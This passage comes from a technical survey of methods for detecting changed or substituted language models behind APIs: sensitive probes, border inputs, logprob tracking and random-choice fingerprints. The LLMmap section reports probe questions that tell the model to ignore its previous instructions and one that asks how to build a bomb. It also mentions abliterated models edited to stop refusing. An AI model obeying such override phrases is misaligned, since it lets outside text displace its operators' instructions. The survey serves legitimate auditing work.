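| Clean data, all weights | 72–100% | 100% | 75–88% | 99.99% |
| Clean data, LoRA | 56–80% | 99.8% | 32–64% | 97.8% |
| Clean data, last three layers | 46–95% | 100% | 50–73% | 99.99% |
| Poisoned data, all weights | 76–100% | 100% | 76–89% | 99.99% |
| Poisoned data, LoRA | 63–87% | 99.8% | 35–55% | 96.4% |
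| Poisoned data, last three layers | 48–96% | 99.6% | 59–74% | 99.99% |
| 4-bit quantization | 56–81% | 99.6% | 62–86% | 99.99% |
| 8-bit quantization | 43–66% | 99.2% | 38–82% | 97.0% |

A five-probe check takes 5 queries with ESF and up to 500 with RESF, yet a single ESF probe had the higher detection rate in 25 of the 40 combinations of model and change. Hu and colleagues did not compare the two methods directly, and differences in training or sampling may explain part of the gap.

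With RESF's detection rules held fixed, optimised prompts detected three to four times as many poisoned copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B as unoptimised prompts did. RESF also detected changes from very short training runs. After ten steps on poisoned data, one probe detected the change 37.7% of the time, and five probes detected it 98.8% of the time.

Large changes were sometimes harder to catch than small ones. An ESF probe computed for Qwen2.5-0.5B detected a swap to the 7-billion-weight model of the same family only 66.6% of the time, but detected full fine-tuning on clean data 95.2% of the time. This fits the earlier point that sensitivity to small changes does not predict how a different model will answer. Single ESF probes detected swaps to models from another family in at least 99.8% of trials, and five probes caught at least 99.8% of swaps, whether within the same family or to another.

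### False alarms

ESF produced no false alarms when the unchanged model sampled from its 50 most likely tokens or fewer, because every token the model could output was already on the list. When Bai and colleagues let the model sample from its top 100 tokens, the false-alarm rate was 11.2% with one probe and 2.8% with five. That drop is hard to reconcile with their rule that any one probe can raise the alarm, since adding probes under that rule should not reduce the false-alarm rate.

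A similar question arises about RESF, because Hu and colleagues do not say how they combined the results of five probes. The reported false-alarm rates were between 0.2% and 1.5% with one probe, depending on the model, and between 0.01% and 0.5% with five. If the probes were independent and any one of them could raise the alarm, a rate of 1.5% would grow to about 7%. Requiring three of the five to agree would reduce false alarms, but it would also cut detection of the clean LoRA change in Mistral from 32% to about 19%, whereas the reported rate with five probes is 97.8%. The one-probe figures are therefore the safer guide to both methods.

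Hu and colleagues also claim that the chance of an unchanged model giving something other than its top token is at most $H/\log|V|$, where $H$ is the entropy and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. This is false when two tokens tie, because the chance is then 50%, while the formula gives a maximum of 5.8% for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. A correct bound is $1-e^{-H}$, so low entropy does limit this kind of variation, but much less than they claim. The measured false-alarm rates don't depend on the formula.

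A bigger gap is that neither group tested whether changes in hardware, batch size or serving software cause false alarms. They varied the sampling settings instead. Probes that react to 8-bit quantization may also react to rounding differences between servers. Before relying on either method's false-alarm rate, a customer would need to measure how much the results vary on the agreed hardware when the model hasn't changed.

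### Who can use computed probes

These probes suit customers who run an open-weight or self-trained model on someone else's servers. Anyone who buys access to a hosted open-weight model can also download the same weights and compute probes on their own hardware, if it is powerful enough. For the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, ESF needed 63 GB of graphics memory and about two and a half minutes per candidate on two Nvidia H20 chips. At that speed, generating all 2,500 candidates one after another would take more than four days. RESF took about eight hours to make 100 probes for a model of that size.

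A provider trying to cheat could recognize these probes by their unusual text and send them to the genuine model. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, was about 20 for ordinary 20-token passages, 5,700 for RESF probes and over 5 million for ESF probes. When Bai and colleagues forced ESF probes to stay close to ordinary text, perplexity fell to 66, but detection fell to 27.6% with one probe and 93.4% with five. Hu and colleagues scattered the 20 tokens through 100 tokens of normal text, which lowered perplexity to 32, and they report that the probes remained robust.

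These experiments suggest roughly how sensitive a one-token probe can be at ordinary temperatures when the tester knows the weights. They do not establish a strict upper limit, because both searches maximise approximations, and the full-gradient probes did better than ESF's when each probe was used alone.

Neither study provides evidence about closed models such as GPT or Claude. Chauvin and colleagues point out that white-box methods work only for known models. Neither group tested whether a probe computed on one model stays sensitive on another, so a tester cannot assume that probes from a small open model will work on a commercial one. The developer of a closed model could compute probes for customers who reach it through another company's cloud. Otherwise, those customers must search for sensitive prompts by sending queries.

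## One-token prompts with two nearly tied answers

A tester without access to the model's weights can find border inputs by trial and error. If a prompt sent three times at temperature 0 returns two different first tokens, those tokens are probably nearly tied. To measure how well such prompts detect changes, researchers need models altered by known amounts. The most detailed evidence comes from TinyChange.

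### The TinyChange benchmark

Chauvin and colleagues designed TinyChange to find the smallest change that a detector can reliably pick up. They applied five kinds of change to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, doubling the size of the change at each level, and produced 290 altered copies. For their later paper on border inputs, they used nine models with up to 9 billion weights and a wider range of change sizes.

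| Change | Original scale | Wider scale |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 1 to 512 steps | 1 to 4,096 steps |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 1 to 512 steps | 1 to 4,096 steps |
| Removing the smallest weights | 1 in 1,024 to all | 1 in a million to all |
| Removing weights at random | 1 in 1,024 to all | 1 in a million to all |
| Adding random noise to every weight (standard deviation) | 0.00003 to 1 | 0.000000001 to 1 |

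Each fine-tuning step trains the model on a single conversation between a real user and GPT-4. Chauvin and colleagues chose this material because it resembles what the models already write, so training on it should be hard to detect. They expect most real updates to be similarly subtle.

The smallest changes on the wider scale are so small that some altered copies may behave exactly like the original. Removing one weight in a million from the smallest model deletes about 470 of its half a billion weights. In bfloat16, the format used for the original benchmark, a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001, so rounding would erase noise of a billionth for nearly every weight. No detector can score above 0.5 on copies that behave exactly like the original. This lowers every detector's average, so scores on the two scales aren't comparable.

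TinyChange does not include quantization, new system prompts or swaps to a different model. Every request in the experiments reached the altered copy, so the results don't cover cases where only some requests reach it.

### Reading the log-probabilities

A tester with grey-box access does not need a border input. In the method that Chauvin and colleagues call logprob tracking, the tester sends the single letter "x", requests one token of output, and records the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Each laboratory test compared ten responses from the original model with ten from the altered copy. The researchers mixed the "x" prompts with other people's prompts so that the logits would vary as they do on a busy server.

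The test has five steps:

1. List every token that appears in any of the 20 responses.
2. If a response omits a token, fill in the lowest log-probability in that response, since the missing value cannot be higher.
3. Average each token's log-probability over the ten earlier responses and over the ten later ones.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all $m$ tokens:

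$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar{a}_i^{\text{before}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{after}}\right|$$

5. Compare $S$ with the values from random splits of the 20 responses into two groups of ten, as Leshin and colleagues do with their distances.

Suppose there are only two tokens, with average log-probabilities of −0.50 and −1.20 before and −0.47 and −1.29 after. Then $S$ is (0.03 + 0.09)/2 = 0.06. If single readings vary by about 0.01, almost no random split will produce a value that large, and the tester can conclude that the model has changed. If they vary by 0.2, a typical split will produce a value about as large, so the result is not evidence of a change.

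The choice of prompt made little difference. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts, ranging in length from one or two tokens to 33, and the longest beat the shortest by only about 0.01 in ROC AUC. This is because a token's log-probability at temperature 1 is its logit minus a term common to all tokens. If the logit of a token with a probability of 0.1% rises by 0.1, its log-probability also rises by almost 0.1, and the tester can read the change directly. A tester who sees only text would see that token about once in 1,000 answers.

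Logprob tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It also scored above 0.9 when only one weight in 1,024 was removed, the smallest change on the original scale.

LoRA fine-tuning was hard for every method to detect. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, 256 LoRA steps moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the LoRA matrices, which can only approximate a full update. They also applied LoRA only to the attention layers, which probably explains part of the difference.

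They compared logprob tracking with two detectors that use only text. MMLU-ALG measures accuracy on exam questions, and Model Equality Testing compares samples of longer answers. The scores below are averages over the original benchmark, and the costs assume the GPT-4.1 prices they used, $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens.

| Detector | ROC AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
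|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| MMLU-ALG | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

These costs assume that each prompt is sent once an hour. The laboratory tests used ten new answers per prompt, which would take ten hours to collect at that rate. Running a complete test every hour would raise all three costs tenfold, to about $1.40 a year for logprob tracking, so the claim that logprob tracking is about 1,000 times cheaper would still hold.

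### Why exam accuracy misses small changes

MMLU is a public multiple-choice exam for language models, and MMLU-ALG uses its 100 questions on abstract algebra. The tester asks each question ten times at temperature 0.1, marks the answers right or wrong, and averages the absolute change in each question's accuracy. This is more sensitive than comparing total scores, where a question the model newly gets wrong can cancel out one it newly gets right.

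On the original benchmark, MMLU-ALG's average was close to logprob tracking's, and the intervals overlap widely. It did much worse on small changes. It scored 0.9 on weight removal only when about one weight in 16 was missing, and Model Equality Testing did so only when half were missing. On the wider fine-tuning scale, Chauvin and colleagues describe MMLU-ALG's detection accuracy as low.

The theory of border inputs suggests that this happens because, at temperature 0.1, only questions where a right and a wrong option are nearly tied can reveal a small change. The tester doesn't know which questions those are, so they pay for 100 prompts of about 105 tokens each, most of which probably wouldn't reveal one. Marking the answers right or wrong loses more information, because a switch from one wrong option to another leaves the score unchanged.

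### Searching for ties

Black-Box Border Input Tracking, or B3IT, keeps only prompts that have already shown two answers. Chauvin and colleagues describe the following procedure:

1. Collect very short prompts, ideally a single token each. If the model's tokenizer is secret, as Claude's is, start with strings that many public tokenizers treat as one token.
2. Send each prompt three times at temperature 0, or the lowest temperature that the service allows, and ask for one token of output.
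3. Keep the prompts that return more than one distinct token, and stop after finding five.
4. Send each of the five 50 times and store the answers as the baseline.
5. At each check, send each of the five three times and compare the answers with the baseline.

Three draws from an even tie all agree 25% of the time, so the search in step 2 misses a quarter of even ties. A fourth draw would miss fewer, but would use more requests on the many prompts that always give the same answer. If a share $f$ of the candidates are even ties and the others never vary, finding one tie takes $4/f$ requests on average with two draws per candidate and $4/f - 2/3$ with three, a difference of less than one request. Four draws take fewer requests than three only if more than 75% of the candidates are ties. If 2% are ties, the averages are 200 requests with two draws, 199 with three and 227 with four.

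Chauvin and colleagues tried 20,000 prompts on each of the nine models and found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs per model, or 0.5% to 6% of the prompts. At those rates, finding five border inputs would take roughly 250 to 2,900 requests and cost at most about five cents at the GPT-4.1 prices above. OLMo-2-7B began every answer with the same token, so the researchers asked it for two tokens and used the second.

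The search is also more likely to keep prompts whose two answers are close to evenly split. A prompt with a 50–50 split passes 75% of the time, compared with 27% for a 90–10 split and 3% for a 99–1 split. The 50 baseline answers then show roughly how even each split is.

### Deciding from 15 answers

Small changes to a model usually break a tie, after which the model gives the same token every time. A tester therefore looks for probes whose three answers all agree. One such probe is weak evidence, because an unchanged even tie also gives three matching answers 25% of the time. If the draws are independent, all five probes will give three matching answers without a change only 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, of the time.

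B3IT's published pseudocode uses a much less strict rule, which raises an alarm if any probe returns a token missing from its baseline or fails to return a token that the baseline contains. With five probes, each evenly tied between two tokens and sampled three times, an unchanged model would trigger a false alarm in 76% of checks (1 − 0.75⁵). The rule is suitable only when the tester draws many more answers at each check.

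For the benchmark, Chauvin and colleagues instead averaged the total variation distance from the baseline over the five probes. If a baseline is evenly split, three matching answers give a distance of 1/2 and a two-to-one split gives 1/6. As long as no new token appears, a threshold on the average is the same as a minimum number of unanimous probes:

| Unanimous probes needed for an alarm | False alarms per check | False alarms per year of hourly checks |
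|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 10.4% | 907 |
| 4 of 5 | 1.6% | 137 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.1% | 9 |

The strictest threshold misses more changes. If an update breaks four of the ties and leaves the fifth even, a tester will detect it in only 25% of checks by requiring unanimous answers on all five prompts, but in every check by requiring them on at least four. A tester who runs hourly checks could use the looser threshold and confirm each alarm with a second round, which takes only 15 more requests.

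The average distance also works when one token is much more likely than the other. If one token has a 90% share, three draws all give the same token 73% of the time even if nothing has changed. But three copies of the common token are only 0.1 away from the baseline, so they add little to the average.

The calculation assumes that the answers are independent, but answers to requests sent together may not be. If the three answers to an unchanged probe agreed 50% of the time instead of 25%, all five probes would be unanimous in 3% of checks, or 274 times a year, even if the probes were independent of one another. Before setting the threshold, a tester can measure how often the answers agree by running many checks over the first few days and counting the unanimous probes.

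### Results in the laboratory

On the wider TinyChange scales, B3IT averaged a ROC AUC of 0.9 and cost about $2.20 a year for 15 requests an hour. The best other text-only method, a version of Model Equality Testing run at temperature 0, scored 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year, about 30 times as much. Logprob tracking still did somewhat better than B3IT. Chauvin and colleagues used the same benchmark to choose B3IT's design of five prompts with three draws each, which may slightly inflate its score, but they also tried many settings for the other methods.

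B3IT scored 0.87 at detecting a single step of fine-tuning, which is a strong result for 15 tokens of text. However, the score covers all alarm thresholds, so it does not show how many one-step changes B3IT would catch at the 0.1% false-alarm rate needed for hourly checks.

The benchmark supports the theory's main prediction that prompts with two nearly tied answers reveal changes that ordinary prompts miss at the same cost. A tester who first searches for such prompts can detect changes from text alone almost as well as from log-probabilities.

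### Border inputs barely carry over

Testers could skip the search if they could share a list of border inputs. To see whether this would work, Chauvin and colleagues compared the border inputs they had found on live endpoints. For each pair of endpoints, they calculated an *odds ratio*, the factor by which a prompt's odds of being a border input on one endpoint change if it is a border input on the other. A ratio of 1 would mean the odds are the same either way.

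When two endpoints served different models, a border input on one was 1.07 times as likely as a random prompt to be a border input on the other (95% interval 1.04 to 1.11). If 2% of all prompts are border inputs on the second model, about 2.1% of the first model's border inputs would be too. Reusing the first model's list is hardly better than picking prompts at random, so testers must search again for each model.

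For endpoints of different providers that advertised the same model, the ratio was 2.40, with an interval of 2.12 to 2.72. This correlation is weak for supposedly identical models, though Chauvin and colleagues consider its existence unsurprising because the model should be the same. With the same 2% base rate, only 4.7% of the prompts would carry over from one provider to another. If both services behaved identically, a prompt with evenly tied answers would pass a second three-draw search 75% of the time. Ties therefore seem to depend on each provider's hardware, software and number format as well as on the weights. Some providers may also have been serving altered models.

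A mismatch between a provider and a reference endpoint on a border input is poor evidence of substitution, because honest providers of the same model often have near-ties on different inputs. Border inputs work best for comparing an endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones.

### When the first token is hidden or costly

Some services do not return the chain of thought that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Chauvin and colleagues could not sample a first token from two such endpoints, both serving OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on Amazon's platform. Some other endpoints returned visible output only after a minimum amount of reasoning, such as 256 tokens. At $12 per million output tokens, sending 15 requests an hour with 256 output tokens each would cost about $400 a year instead of $2.20.

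A provider can also set a minimum output length. Chauvin and colleagues noticed that, on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. If every answer used all 16 tokens, hourly B3IT checks would cost about $26 a year.

Some endpoints show few or no ties at temperature 0. Raising the temperature slightly makes the output vary on more prompts, but some of those prompts have a clear gap between their top two tokens, so a small change to the model affects their output less. Since many endpoints behave differently at exactly 0 than just above it, a tester should record the baseline and run the checks at the same temperature.

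One-token probes can also miss changes that affect only later text. For example, a provider could make a model end its answers sooner without changing the first token's probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues think such changes are rare, because most updates affect the first token too.

### What an alarm means

An alarm shows that the endpoint's outputs have shifted, but not why. In December 2025, the monitoring system built by Leshin and colleagues detected a change in a model served by the provider Parasail. The company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. Border inputs are probably even more prone to alarms from hardware changes than that system's fixed prompts, because a small difference in rounding can change which of two nearly tied answers the model gives.

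An alarm also doesn't show whether the model got better or worse. The probes are single tokens with no useful answer, so neither reply is better than the other. B3IT often detects a single fine-tuning step, which most users would be unlikely to notice in an ordinary conversation. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin argues that small changes are acceptable if providers disclose them, because users can then check whether their own applications still work. When a provider discloses nothing, users can run a canary prompt hourly for a few dollars a year and send their more expensive regression prompts only after an alarm.

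## Prompts that ask for a random choice

Testers need a different kind of prompt from border inputs to check whether a provider serves the advertised model in the first place. One simple option is to ask the model to pick a random number, letter or colour.

### Why random picks differ between models

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) reports the results of asking models 30 times each, at temperature 1, to name a random number between 1 and 100. GPT-4o mostly answered 42, 37 or 57. Claude Sonnet 5 most often answered 47, Llama 3.3 most often answered 53, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. An even choice among 100 numbers would have an entropy of 6.6 bits. Across ten such tasks in four languages, the 165 models in the study had a median entropy of 1 bit, and the most common answer typically made up 71% of the draws.

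No answer to these prompts is wrong, so training puts little pressure on different models to give the same one. Bruckner attributes models' preferences for particular answers to how a model splits the candidate answers into tokens, how often they occurred in its training text, and how developers tuned it afterwards. An option's position can also matter. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) summarises work by Guo and colleagues, who removed the names of the options in rock–paper–scissors and found that models still favoured certain positions.

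The preferences are also fairly stable within a model. Bruckner split each model's answers in half and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between halves, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. For a single prompt, the median was 0.075 between halves from the same model and 0.489 between halves from different models.

It helps to ask for one choice per request. In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Zhao and colleagues found that numbers from separate requests passed fewer tests of randomness than numbers listed in one response. A model writing a list can balance later picks against earlier ones, which probably hides some of its preferences.

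### An audit with five prompts

Miao, Niu and colleagues turned these preferences into a statistical test, distributional fingerprint auditing, in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* The test is for relays, which are services that resell access to other companies' models. It has six steps:

1. Write five prompts that each ask for a choice from a fixed set of options. The researchers used three in English and two in Chinese.
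2. Send each prompt 1,000 times to a reference endpoint and count the answers. Answers that break the format get a category of their own.
3. Send each prompt 50 times to the relay, with the same settings, and count those answers too.
4. For each prompt, compute a p-value for the difference between the two sets of counts.
5. Combine the five p-values into one.
6. Raise an alarm if the combined p-value is 5% or less.

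Step 4 uses Pearson's chi-squared test. It pools the old and new answers to estimate how many of each the tester should expect if nothing differs, then adds up the discrepancies:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(\text{observed} - \text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}$$

Suppose the reference endpoint answers A 700 times and B 300 times, and the relay answers each 25 times. A makes up 69% of the combined answers, so the tester would expect about 34.5 As and 15.5 Bs from the relay. The chi-squared statistic over all four counts is 8.9, which gives a p-value of about 0.3%.

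Now suppose that the other four prompts do not separate the two models at all, and each has a p-value of 50%. Averaging the five p-values would give 40% and bury the evidence. Adding up the chi-squared values would give 5.7%, just short of an alarm. The Cauchy combination test instead transforms each p-value before averaging:

$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p_j\right)\right], \qquad p_{\text{combined}} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arctan T}{\pi}$$

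The tangent turns 50% into zero and 0.3% into about 112. The average is then about 22, which gives a combined p-value of 1.4%. Adding the four weak prompts therefore makes the p-value five times that of the strong prompt alone, however close to 50% the weak ones are. A strong enough result on one prompt will always remain significant after this increase. The formula also works when the p-values are correlated, as they may be when requests share a server.

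The same formula also lets an unusually good match on one prompt cancel a mismatch on another, because it turns a p-value close to 1 into a large negative number. The published algorithm assigns a p-value of exactly 1 when both endpoints give the same answer every time, which makes the tangent minus infinity. Implemented as written, the method would never raise an alarm if the test included one such prompt. The same would happen if the relay's answers matched the baseline proportions exactly. A tester using the method should leave out prompts with only one observed answer and cap the remaining p-values below 1.

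### Swapping 16 models

Miao and colleagues tested 16 models from 10 families, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and several open-weight models. They paired each model, as the advertised one, with each of the other 15 as its substitute, which gave 240 ordered pairs. They ran 1,000 audits per pair, with 250 requests in each audit.

For most pairs, the mean combined p-value was between 0.01% and 0.1%. The algorithm raises any single p-value below 0.01% to that level, so the mean could not go lower. The hardest swap to detect was Tencent's Hy3 in place of GLM-5.3, with a mean of about 0.5%. When the advertised model was answering, the means were between 50% and 63%. Swaps within a family, such as one Claude model for another, were also clearly detectable.

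For four of the models, Miao and colleagues varied the number of answers and counted correct decisions across all 16 possible serving models. With 10 answers per prompt, 91.5% of decisions were correct for GLM-5.3 and 97.8% for DeepSeek Flash. With 50, more than 99.5% were correct for all four models. Honest service is only one of the 16 cases in each average, so a score of 99.5% is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 8%. The chi-squared formula is also an approximation that works best when every expected count is at least about five, which with 50 answers requires every option to have a share of at least about 10%. A tester who needs a reliable false-alarm rate could instead compute the p-values from random splits of the pooled answers.

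For these four models, an audit cost $0.003 to $0.048 and a baseline cost $0.06 to $0.96. One audit a day would cost at most about $18 a year.

The stored baselines can also help identify the substitute. The tester calculates how probable the relay's answers would be under each candidate model and picks the model that makes them most probable. In simulations, this picked the right model 63% of the time with one answer per prompt and 98% with five. If the relay sends only some requests to a substitute, the tester estimates both which model it is and its share of the traffic. When half of the simulated requests went to a substitute, the typical error in the estimated share was 6 percentage points with 50 answers per prompt. The simulations drew answers from the same baselines that the tester used to judge those answers, so the results don't account for errors in the baselines. They also assume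 that the substitute is one of the candidates.

### When only the settings differ

A relay may serve the right model but add its own system prompt or ignore the user's temperature setting. To test how such changes affect the audit, Miao and colleagues kept the model fixed and tried 26 of them, running 100 audits for each combination of model and change.

The mildest changes, such as a neutral system prompt, a slightly different temperature or a shorter output limit, set off the alarm in at most 31% of audits of Claude Sonnet 5.5, but some of them often did so for the other three models. Style instructions, such as to answer directly or in lower case, set it off in at least 99% of audits of DeepSeek Flash. Larger changes, such as a persona or a preference for the last option, always set it off for GPT-6 Sol, but a few never did for Claude Sonnet 5.5 or DeepSeek Flash.

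These would be false alarms if the tester accused the relay of swapping the model, but they would still be evidence that it had not passed on the request as written. To tell the two cases apart, the tester could collect more baselines under common system prompts and settings and check whether any of them matches the relay's answers.

### A larger census

Sixteen models are few compared with what a large gateway offers. Bruckner's census of 165 models on OpenRouter gives a better idea of how often two models happen to have similar preferences. It covered 40 prompts (ten tasks in each of four languages) and collected about 326,000 answers for $34.

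Bruckner scored each comparison by averaging the Jensen–Shannon divergence over the prompts. He reports the *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where the test rejects genuine models as often as it accepts impostors. This rate fell from 23.3% with one prompt to 10.6% with eight, 9.5% with 16 and 7.3% with all 40.

A check with 16 prompts and 15 answers to each takes 240 requests, almost the same as the 250 in the five-prompt audit, but its error rate is far higher. Several differences between the studies could explain this. For these comparisons, Bruckner had only 15 baseline answers per prompt rather than 1,000, had ten times as many models, and used one distance threshold for all of them. Two small samples from a model with widely spread answers can look far apart by chance, which a p-value accounts for but a fixed threshold does not.

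The census also shows how much results may vary between honest providers of the same model. For 34 pairs of providers serving the same model, the median distance was 0.227, compared with 0.140 for two halves of one model's data and 0.463 for different models. Ten of the 34 pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of different-model pairs. Even GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure and GPT-4 from OpenAI were 0.392 apart. Bruckner lists updated weights, agreed quantization and caching as possible innocent causes. Where possible, a tester should therefore take the baseline from the provider whose service the endpoint is supposed to match.

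The census did not include models that always reason before answering. Their final answer follows hidden reasoning that varies between requests, so its distribution may differ from that of an immediate answer. This limits the method's use on current services, many of which do not let users turn reasoning off.

### Detecting a partial swap

Mixed routing weakens the evidence because most answers still come from the advertised model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) built IRIS, a method for this case. Its prompts request coin flips, digits, numbers in a range or short random sequences. A classifier then uses 179 features of each answer, such as how often each symbol occurs and how long the runs are, to estimate which known model wrote it.

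The most useful answers for detecting mixed routing are those that the advertised model almost never gives, which Zhang and colleagues call *tells*. Suppose that half of the substitute's answers are tells, that the advertised model never produces one, and that the provider sends 10% of requests to the substitute. Then 5% of all answers are tells, and a tester who sends 59 requests has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the provider halves the substitute's share, the tester needs about twice as many requests for the same chance.

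Without tells, the tester has to notice that ordinary answers have become slightly more or less common. Halving the substitute's share of requests halves this shift, so the tester needs about four times as many requests to detect it. Besides helping to tell models apart, an uneven distribution is therefore useful because it can leave more answers that the advertised model never gives, and any of these could serve as a tell.

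Zhang and colleagues simulated mixed routing by blending real answers from 17 models on OpenRouter. With 30% of requests going to the substitute and 80 requests per audit, IRIS detected 85% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. The detection rate covers 218 of the 272 ordered pairs of models. The researchers excluded the other 54 because the two models' answers were too similar, often because the models were close relatives. If IRIS missed all of those, its detection rate over all pairs would be 68%. A dishonest provider would probably substitute a close relative, since a smaller version of the same model is cheap and its answers look familiar to users.

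Asking for a sequence yields more information per request than asking for a single symbol. In tests on six Qwen3 models, the best sequence prompts reached an ROC AUC of 0.95 with one request, while asking for a single coin flip did not reach that level with 48 requests. Identification gets harder as the number of candidate models grows. *Forty Questions* (2026), a study of one-word answers to fixed questions, reports that IRIS identified the right model 96.5% of the time among 17 endpoints with 8 requests, but only 90% of the time among 45 models, even with 16 requests.

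Unlike border inputs, IRIS works best at a temperature of about 1, and it gains nothing from repeated requests under greedy decoding.

### Telling configurations apart

Zhang and colleagues deliberately ignore temperature changes, since those do not save the provider money. IRIS estimated that 4% of requests had gone to a substitute when only the temperature differed, and 53% when the model differed. A very similar prompt can be made to detect temperature changes instead.

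*FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for regulators to recognise the exact configuration they tested. The method prompts the model for a long random sequence of two symbols, such as 0 and 1 or "car" and "sun". A classifier then takes 57 statistics of the sequence as input, 31 of them from a standard test suite for random-number generators. For most word pairs, the likelier word was more than twice as probable as the other at more than three quarters of the positions. The model's preferences, rather than random sampling, therefore determine most of the sequence, so anything that changes those preferences can change the pattern.

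The benchmark had 237 configurations of 25 open-weight models, with different temperatures, system prompts and quantization levels. It also included *abliterated* copies, whose weights had been edited to stop them refusing harmful requests. With 32 sequences, FLIPS identified the exact configuration 77% of the time, compared with 0.4% for random guessing. It almost always identified the underlying model. Most of its errors were between two system prompts or two quantization levels of the same model, and 8-bit quantization was harder to recognise than 4-bit.

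FLIPS distinguishes between temperatures and IRIS does not, largely because their classifiers were trained with different labels. Richardeau and colleagues gave every temperature its own label when training FLIPS, while Zhang and colleagues labelled answers only by model when training IRIS.

Ordinary prompts can provide the same kind of information. In *DISTDNA*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) sent 20 everyday instructions four times each, converted the answers into vectors and compared their distributions. This method identified the correct model among 115 candidates 81% of the time by choosing the nearest stored example, and 90% of the time with a trained classifier. Sampling settings were a serious obstacle, because lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 changed a model's answers slightly more, on average, than replacing the model with another from the same family. The researchers therefore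 stored eight examples of each model, collected at different settings.

### Asking the model who it is

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, took the most direct approach and wrote questions meant to reveal a model's identity. From about 50 candidates, they selected eight that worked well together:

- Two ask who created the model and exactly which model it is.
- Two ask for the size of its training dataset and its data cutoff date.
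- One asks how to build a bomb, to see how the model words its refusal.
- Two ask whether climate change is a pressing issue and whether 9/11 was real.
- One mixes French, English and Spanish in a greeting.

Three of these, including both questions about identity, also tell the model to ignore its previous instructions, so that its system prompt has less influence on the answer.

Even false answers can help identify a model. SOLAR, a model from Upstage, answered that it was GPT-3, probably because its training data included text by OpenAI's models. A classifier can still learn to recognize SOLAR by its tendency to give this answer. Among 42 models, LLMmap identified the correct one 95.3% of the time with all eight questions and about 90% of the time with three.

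Pasquini and colleagues wanted the result to stay the same when an application changed its system prompt or sampling settings. They preferred questions whose answers varied little within a model, then trained the classifier on up to 75 configurations of each model and gave them all that model's label. This taught the classifier to ignore differences between configurations. Ignoring them helps identify the model inside an unfamiliar application, but it is harmful in a drift alarm, which has to react to those differences.

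Two experiments show the effect. Pasquini and colleagues compared five fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B with the original. The abliterated version had the closest fingerprint, even though it answered requests that the original refused. When Richardeau and colleagues retrained LLMmap to recognise their 237 configurations, it reached only 33% accuracy, with almost no improvement after the fourth question. Relabelling the training data was not enough, which suggests that the questions also fail to bring out much of the difference between configurations, or that LLMmap discards it when it represents the answers.

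### Small updates of the same model

In a swap trial, the two models' most common answers often differ, so a few dozen draws are enough to tell them apart. A small update leaves the most common answers the same and slightly changes how often the model gives them. That change is much harder to detect, as the earlier example of a tied prompt shows.

At temperature 1, a logit shift of 0.1 moves an even split only to 52.5–47.5. With 1,000 baseline answers and 50 new ones, a chi-squared test at the 5% level would flag this shift about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if nothing had changed. Reaching 80% power would require a shift of about 0.8, which turns an even split into 69–31. A test that detects nearly all of 240 swaps could therefore still miss a light round of fine-tuning almost every time.

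The results of FLIPS on unfamiliar configurations support the same conclusion. Richardeau and colleagues withheld a tenth of their configurations from training and tested whether the method flagged them as unknown, much as a monitor would have to flag a new version. It flagged 41% of the unknown configurations, and 77% of its flags were wrong. In 91% of cases, the known configuration it rated most similar differed from the unknown one in only one respect, such as the system prompt.

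Bruckner measured stability over a short period, not over months, so it is unclear how long a stored set of preferences remains valid. If the developer updates the official model, an honest relay that switches to the new version will no longer match the old baseline. A tester should therefore collect new answers from the reference endpoint before accusing a relay. This costs less than a dollar for each of the four models that Miao and colleagues priced.

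## Questions at the edge of what a model knows or can do

Questions with right answers can show whether a model has become better or worse, which random choices cannot. But most are poor probes, because nearly all models pass them or nearly all fail. To find better ones, a tester can keep questions that the model gets right about half the time, or questions about obscure facts that it always answers the same way, even if the answer is wrong.

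### Why middling questions carry the most information

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, predicts the chance $p$ that a test-taker passes a question. In its simplest form, $p$ depends only on the test-taker's ability $\theta$ and the question's difficulty $b$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty passes half the time. The pass rate is 73% when its ability is one unit above the difficulty and 95% when it is three units above.

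The *Fisher information* measures how much one answer reveals about $\theta$. It equals the squared slope of $p$ divided by the variance of a single answer, as in the SNR formula for two tokens, and simplifies to $p(1-p)$. It falls from 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% to 0.0475 at 95% or 5%.

Suppose an update lowers a model's ability by 0.2. Its pass rate drops from 50% to 45% on middling questions and from 95% to 94% on easy ones. A tester who knows the baseline exactly, accepts a 5% false alarm rate and wants 80% power needs about 620 answers to the middling questions or about 2,900 to the easy ones. The ratio, about 4.7, is slightly below the 5.3 that the formula gives for a very small loss.

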